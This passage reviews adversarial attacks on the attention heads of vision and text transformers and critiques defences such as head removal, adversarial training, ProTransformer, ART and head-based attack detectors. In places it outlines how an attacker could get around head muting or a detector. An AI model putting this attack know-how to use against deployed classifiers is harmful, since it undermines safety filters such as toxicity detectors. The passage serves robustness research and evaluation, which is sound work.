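| All layers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Layer 1 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 36.3% |
| Layer 2 | 4.4% | 39.1% | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Layer 6 | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 8 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 18.4% |
| Layer 12 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 25.4% |

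Layer 1 was the best single target in ViT-B and the worst in ViT-T and DeiT-T. In DeiT-B, targeting even the best layer, layer 8, produced a weaker attack than not targeting attention at all. An attacker would have to try the layers one by one on each model.

Training seems to affect vulnerability as much as layout does. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) tested realistic patches on four base-sized ViTs fine-tuned to recognise people. The attack succeeded 40.0% of the time on one model and 99.97% on another, and they attribute much of the difference to pretraining. A list of vulnerable heads from one ViT may therefore be of little use for attacking another, even if both have heads in the same positions.

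### Attention or the feed-forward layers?

An ordinary attack may cause the most disturbance outside attention. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed an attack through the 12 layers of ViT-B. They altered 500 images slightly so that the model's final representation of each matched that of an unrelated image, then compared every layer's outputs for the clean and altered images.

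The first three layers changed little. In the middle layers, the outputs of the feed-forward (MLP) blocks began to diverge, and in the last three layers the attention outputs diverged strongly too. Islam and colleagues also looked for neurons that ranked among the most important only on the attacked image. They scored importance by multiplying activation by gradient. These neurons appeared earlier and in larger numbers in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks.

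A large disturbance in the MLP blocks may begin as a small change passed on by an attention head, since each MLP block receives what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream and can amplify it. The attack also targeted the final representation, and such an attack would tend to neglect the attention weights for the reason Lovisotto and colleagues give. The finding is a good reason not to assume that heads account for most of an ordinary attack's effect, but it doesn't limit the damage that an attack aimed at them could do.

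Robustness, by contrast, seems to depend heavily on the first attention block, at least in CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved parts of a CLIP model trained on attacked images into the standard version. Replacing the layer that turns pixels into tokens raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 55.0%, and replacing the first attention block as well raised it to 80.7%.

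That block's output had become almost independent of its input. Nie and colleagues compared its output on a plain white image with its output on 500 random images and found an average similarity of 0.95, against 0.37 in standard CLIP. An attacker can do little to heads whose output hardly depends on the image. But the transfer replaced all the heads in the block together, so the robust accuracy figures don't show which heads mattered.

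### Is focused attention easier to attack?

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue in *PatchGuard* that a layer is easier to attack when each token attends to only a few others. They derive an upper limit on how much an attacker must change a layer's input to produce a given change in its output. This limit grows with the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of $S$, the matrix of attention weights.

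If each of two tokens attends to itself with weight 0.9 and to the other with weight 0.1, the eigenvalues of $S$ are 1 and 0.8, and the largest eigenvalue of the inverse is 1/0.8 = 1.25. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2, and the largest eigenvalue of the inverse rises to 5. Spreading attention more evenly averages away more of a change that pushes the two tokens in opposite directions, so the attacker needs a larger change.

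The argument is weaker than it looks because we can't work out from an upper limit how much the attacker needs. In both examples, a change that shifts the two tokens in the same direction passes through the averaging at full strength, and an attacker who can alter the whole image can choose such a change.

The experiments are more persuasive. Nafez and colleagues sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely attention spread in the last layer, and PGD attacks did less damage to the groups with wider attention. They also added a training penalty that raises small attention weights in that layer. This increased the detection score under attack from 60.7% to 71.1% on MVTec, a dataset for finding defects in manufactured products. With a penalty five times as strong, the score was only 64.1%, so wider attention helps only up to a point.

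These attacks made small changes to whole images instead of adding patches. A patch can make a head focus on one token even if it normally spreads its attention widely, so wide attention on clean images may give less protection against Attention-Fool. The penalty also covers every head in the last layer, so the experiment doesn't identify heads that are especially easy to attack.

### Where researchers have identified particular heads

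Researchers have had more success identifying specific heads for a simpler kind of patch, a written word. In a typographic attack, someone puts a misleading label on an object, such as the word "radio" on a teapot, and CLIP classifies the word instead of the object. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the heads.

*Dyslexify* (2025) reports that CLIP's attention layers add information about the written word to the class token, while its MLP layers remove or obscure it. The study therefore searches only the attention heads for the responsible circuit. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found heads that respond disproportionately to text in images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a statistical threshold in each layer to separate heads that process written words from those that process the meaning of the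 picture.

These heads probably stand out because CLIP learned to read text as a distinct skill in training, and the attack exploits that skill. An optimised patch isn't limited to text, so it can exploit whichever heads are useful for attacking a given image, and those may differ between images.

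## Can a classifier be protected by acting on its vulnerable heads?

Removing a few heads from a toxicity classifier can correct its predictions on most of the texts that fooled it, with little apparent loss of clean accuracy. However, those texts were written to fool the intact model, and an attacker can write new ones against the model with the heads removed. Some of the evidence for two other approaches, training attention to be less fragile and using heads to detect attacks, has the same weakness.

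### Removing heads compared with retraining

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared removing each classifier's top two complicit heads with two ways of retraining it. The first, the fast gradient method (FGM), is a cheap form of adversarial training. At each training step it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the word embeddings $e$, then shifts the embeddings a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

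$$e' = e + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The classifier then learns to give the right label for the shifted embeddings too. FGM takes one such step, while PGD takes many. The second way, data augmentation, adds texts that have already been attacked to the training data, with their correct labels. Here, one attacked text was added for every three clean ones.

Each cell below gives accuracy on clean text, then on attacked text. The clean texts have each dataset's natural mix of classes.

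| Classifier | No defence | Two heads removed | FGM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

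On Jigsaw, removing heads gave the highest accuracy on attacked text, and augmentation reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points. On ToxiGen, augmentation gave the highest accuracy on attacked text by a wide margin without reducing clean accuracy, and removing heads gave the lowest.

On Jigsaw, removing heads beat augmentation by only one text out of 503 on BERT, and beat FGM by only ten out of 242 on RoBERTa. These counts follow from the percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of texts.

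Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the reversal to how each classifier is organised. They argue that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on one bottleneck head, so removing it disables the attack, while retraining on attacked text disrupts the head they need to classify clean text accurately. In their account, the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many heads, so they can learn from the new examples without losing anything essential.

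This is a hypothesis, because the two datasets also differ in their mix of classes. Most of the attacked Jigsaw texts are non-toxic texts wrongly flagged as toxic, and removing the heads mainly shifts the classifier's answers towards "non-toxic". Answering "non-toxic" every time would do better on these texts than any of the three defences.

Augmentation may have shifted RoBERTa in the opposite direction. After augmentation, it misclassified 16.4% of unperturbed Jigsaw comments. Only 7.9% of those comments are toxic, so more than half of its errors must be false alarms.

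One test of the bottleneck explanation would be to attack equal numbers of toxic and harmless Jigsaw comments and repeat the comparison. If the explanation is right, removing heads should still work better than augmentation. A more direct test would train several classifiers on the same data but make some less dependent on the top head, for example by switching it off at random during training. As that dependence falls, augmentation should become more effective than head removal.

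### The collapse of FGM on Jigsaw

FGM training helped the Jigsaw classifiers at first but stopped helping almost immediately. The table gives their accuracy on attacked text after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

| Epoch | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 69.0% | 31.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 12.4% | 34.0% | 25.1% |
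| 3 | 42.7% | 24.8% | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 23–32% | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 23–32% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| 6–10 | 11–20% | 23–32% | 31–34% | 34–39% |

Clean accuracy on Jigsaw stayed near 94% throughout, so it did not reveal the drop in accuracy on attacked text. For each classifier, the earlier comparison uses the FGM epoch with the highest accuracy on attacked text. That choice favors FGM on Jigsaw, where it would have done much worse than head removal after the full ten epochs.

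Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the same bottleneck heads, L9H5 in BERT and L6H1 in RoBERTa. They argue that gradients through these heads dominate FGM's shifts, and that the classifier relies on the heads even more until it becomes brittle. They don't report measuring the gradients or the heads' importance during training.

Three experiments would test this account. Ablating the heads after every epoch should show L9H5 becoming more crucial around epoch 4, when BERT collapsed. L9H5 should also account for a growing share of FGM's gradient before then. Holding L9H5 at zero throughout FGM training should prevent the collapse.

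The collapse could also have come from the classifier becoming slightly more likely to predict "toxic". Most of the attacked Jigsaw texts are harmless, so this shift could make it misclassify many of them at once while hardly changing its clean accuracy. Scoring toxic and harmless texts separately at each epoch would show whether this happened.

### Old attacks on a changed model

All of these tests seem to use texts built to fool the original classifiers. The undefended models score almost zero on them, every defence's score is consistent with the same fixed set of texts, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't report rerunning the attack on a defended model.

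Almost any change to a classifier can make some old attacks fail. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 comments, and a second classifier is then trained on the same data from a different random start, with no defence. The second classifier might get 30 of the 60 stored attack texts right, because the attack exploited details of the first classifier's weights. It looks 50% robust on those texts, yet a fresh attack might fool it on 60 comments again. The stored set also omits the 40 comments on which the first attack failed, so the test misses any of those that the second classifier now gets wrong.

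This effect can be large. Few of the texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa also fooled Llama Guard 2, but most of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's direct attacks on it succeeded.

A defence must therefore be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defended model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences. The defences' designers had already tested nearly all of them against attacks meant to be adaptive, but those attacks had flaws such as a badly chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating tests against earlier attacks only as a sanity check, because one can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack.

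An adaptive attack on head removal would be simple. An attacker with the model's weights would set the same head masks to zero and run PGD as before, because gradients still flow through the rest of the network. The resulting robust accuracy would be worth comparing with that of the intact classifiers on Jigsaw, which is roughly 27% for BERT and 62% for RoBERTa. If removing the heads hardly raised these figures, the attack would be working through other heads or other parts of the network.

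The comparison also lacks the control suggested earlier, removing random heads of similar size. For FGM and augmentation, the matching control is an ordinary classifier retrained from a new random start. The comparison should also show recovery separately for false alarms and for toxic comments that evaded detection.

### Muting the heads that read text

The case for removing heads is stronger for typographic attacks on CLIP, where a misleading written word causes the error. The word "radio" written on a teapot isn't tuned to one set of weights, so a small change to the model is less likely to undo the attack by accident.

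Two methods intervene more narrowly than switching a head off everywhere. *Dyslexify* removes the chosen heads' contributions to the class token and leaves their contributions to every other token alone. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* moves the chosen heads' attention from the image patches to the class token. This second method improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of typographic attacks, and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

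To find the heads, the second method pastes text into images at known positions and uses gradient attribution. For a feature that a head detects, let $g_j$ be how strongly token $j$'s value supports the feature and $a_j$ the attention weight on that token. The gradient with respect to the token's score before softmax is

$$a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big).$$

The method keeps the positive gradients and takes the ratio of their average on patches with text to their average on other patches. Softmax saturation shrinks these gradients, but the ratio largely cancels the shrinkage. A second score measures the visual similarity of the images that activate each feature, because images that activate a text-reading feature may have little in common except the writing.

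A refined version mutes a head only when its output is unusually large for a clean image. It measures the size $\varphi$ of the head's contribution to the class token and mutes the head if

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on images without text, and $\theta$ is a threshold. This makes the cost on clean images close to zero. It also gives an attacker a clear target, which is to find lettering that misleads CLIP while keeping $\varphi$ below the threshold.

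### Making attention less fragile

Liong and colleagues proposed a defence called S-Attend alongside HackAttend. During training, it randomly blocks attention links in every head with a fixed probability, for which they tried 10%, 20% and 50%. The classifier learns not to depend on any single link, and training needs no attacked examples.

The next table compares S-Attend's best setting on each task with FreeLB, an adversarial training method that takes several gradient steps on the embeddings, and with data augmentation with texts generated by TextFooler.

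| Model | ReClor, clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | DREAM, clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 51.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| FreeLB | 50.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% | 65.1% | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | 47.8% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 54.1% |
| S-Attend | 52.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 53.7% |

These results look too good. On ReClor, every defence reduces the accuracy lost to attacks from about 50 points to less than 2. Liong and colleagues measured robust accuracy on "adversarial augmented test sets", which suggests that the attack texts were generated against ordinary BERT and then reused on the defended models. Other studies found FreeLB much weaker. In *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024), TextFooler cut a FreeLB model's accuracy on news articles from 94.2% to 38.0%. The tasks differ, but probably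 not enough to explain the gap.

HackAttend is a harder test because it uses the defended model's own gradients to select its links. The figures below are the attack's success rates, so lower is better for the defence.

| Task and share of links blocked | Ordinary BERT | FreeLB | S-Attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor, 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ReClor, 0.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| DREAM, 1% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
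| DREAM, 0.1% | 91.2% | 88.3% | 85.1% |

S-Attend helped a little at the smaller budget and hardly at all at the larger one. HackAttend is stronger than a real attack on the input because it has access to the inside of the model, so S-Attend would not necessarily fail against new word substitutions. The result does suggest that training with randomly blocked links prepares a model poorly for an attacker who blocks the most damaging ones.

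S-Attend treats all heads alike, as do two other changes to attention. Hou and colleagues start from the fact that a head's output is a weighted average, so one extreme value can pull it a long way. Their ProTransformer gives less weight to values far from the average. If $z$ is the current average and $v_j$ the value at token $j$, it multiplies the attention weight on that token by

$$w_j = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j - z\rVert} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right),$$

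rescales the weights to sum to 1, and takes a new average. It does this about three times.

Suppose a head attends equally to three tokens with values 1.0, 1.2 and 9.0, and an attacker produced the 9.0. The ordinary average is 3.73. With $\gamma = 4$, the attacked value is more than 4 away from that average, so it gets no weight, and the new average is 1.11.

The method protects the value route better than the weight route. If the attacker instead draws 98% of the attention to the token with value 9.0, the average starts at 8.84, so the method treats the two clean values as outliers and discards them. An attack such as Attention-Fool, which makes heads attend to a patch, would therefore be an important test.

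ProTransformer needs no retraining. On the news articles, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.7% to 39.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Combining it with adversarial training gave 56.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training alone. The gain for RoBERTa was smaller, from 13.0% to 24.4%. Three rounds of reweighting increased BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

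It also helped ViT, an image transformer, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, ViT's accuracy rose from 0.26% to 33.4%.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, change the training loss instead. They calculate an upper limit $A[i,f,j,g]$ on how fast feature $f$ of the attention output at token $i$ can change with feature $g$ of the input at token $j$. Training then penalises the sum of these limits over all layers:

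$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{i,f,j,g} A[i,f,j,g],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The limits cover both the weight route and the value route.

The strongest results are on text. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples each from IMDB, a set of film reviews, and QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

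| Dataset and model | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary BERT | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| IMDB, ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI, ordinary BERT | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI, ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

An epoch of training on IMDB took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training. When Bouri and colleagues varied $\lambda$, eight of the nine settings gave clean accuracy above 99.6% on IMDB, far higher than BERT's usual 92%. This suggests a measurement error and casts some doubt on the IMDB figures.

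The image results come from weak attacks. Bouri and colleagues used a single-step attack and "PGD-2", which appears to be PGD with two steps. An undefended small ViT kept 22.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-2, while the ViT that Hou and colleagues tested kept almost none under PGD with the same pixel budget. ART raised the small ViT's accuracy under PGD-2 to 48.3%, but longer attacks could well lower that.

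ART cut the summed limits in one ViT layer from 833 to 0.04. Such a large reduction could also leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow, even if damaging inputs still exist. Testing the image models with attacks that use only the model's outputs would check for this. On text, BERT-ATTACK already uses only the model's outputs, so vanishing gradients can't explain ART's gains against it.

### Detecting attacks from the pattern of heads

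Knowledge of heads can also help to flag an attacked input without repairing the classifier. Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, find a small set of heads that is enough to reproduce the model's answer on each input. They use three steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and give each head an adjustable mask between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the masks for ten rounds to lower the loss on the answer that the full model gave.
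3. Keep the heads whose masks reach at least 80% of the largest mask, and relax this threshold if the remaining heads give a different answer.

Usually only 20 to 40 of BERT's 144 heads remain. On an attacked input, the method looks for heads that support the wrong answer, since that is the answer the model gave.

A second, small network then classifies the input as attacked or clean. It receives the 144 mask values and the results of two tests of how stable the model's answer is. In the first, Biju and colleagues switch the middle layers' selected heads off and their unselected heads on, then check whether the answer changes. In the second, they attach a classifier to each earlier layer and check whether its answer differs from the model's. More than two of these classifiers differed from the model on 52.5% of attacked inputs but only 23.1% of clean ones.

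Across ten datasets and 11 types of attack that changed words or characters, the detector's accuracy averaged 83.3%, ranging from 72.6% on MNLI to 91.8% on AG News. With the mask values alone, accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 83.1%, so the pattern of heads carries much of the information. When trained on three-quarters of the attack types, the detector scored 67.0% to 83.6% on the rest. When trained on only a quarter of them, it scored 57.4% to 66.8%.

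The detector may be recognising the classifier's errors rather than attacks, because the classifier got every clean example right and every attacked example wrong. Adding clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong would separate the two possibilities. An error detector would still be useful, but it would provide less evidence about how attacks use heads.

Even 90% accuracy would produce many false alarms where attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 comments are attacked and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacked and clean comments, it catches 9 attacks and also flags 99 clean comments. Finding the masks is also slow. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the ten rounds take about 30 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

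Biju and colleagues didn't attack the detector itself, and no later study seems to have done so. Tramèr and colleagues broke a detector for image classifiers that also relied on how stable the model's prediction is. It rejected images whose predictions changed under random noise, and images that were too hard to push over a decision boundary. They built an image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then blended it with the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this cut accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

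Another of their techniques could target the head masks more directly. The attacker picks a clean input from the wrong class and alters the attacked input until the model's internal vectors for the two are similar. If the vectors match closely enough, the masks should match too. This would be harder with text than with images, because the attacker has to swap whole words to make the vectors match.
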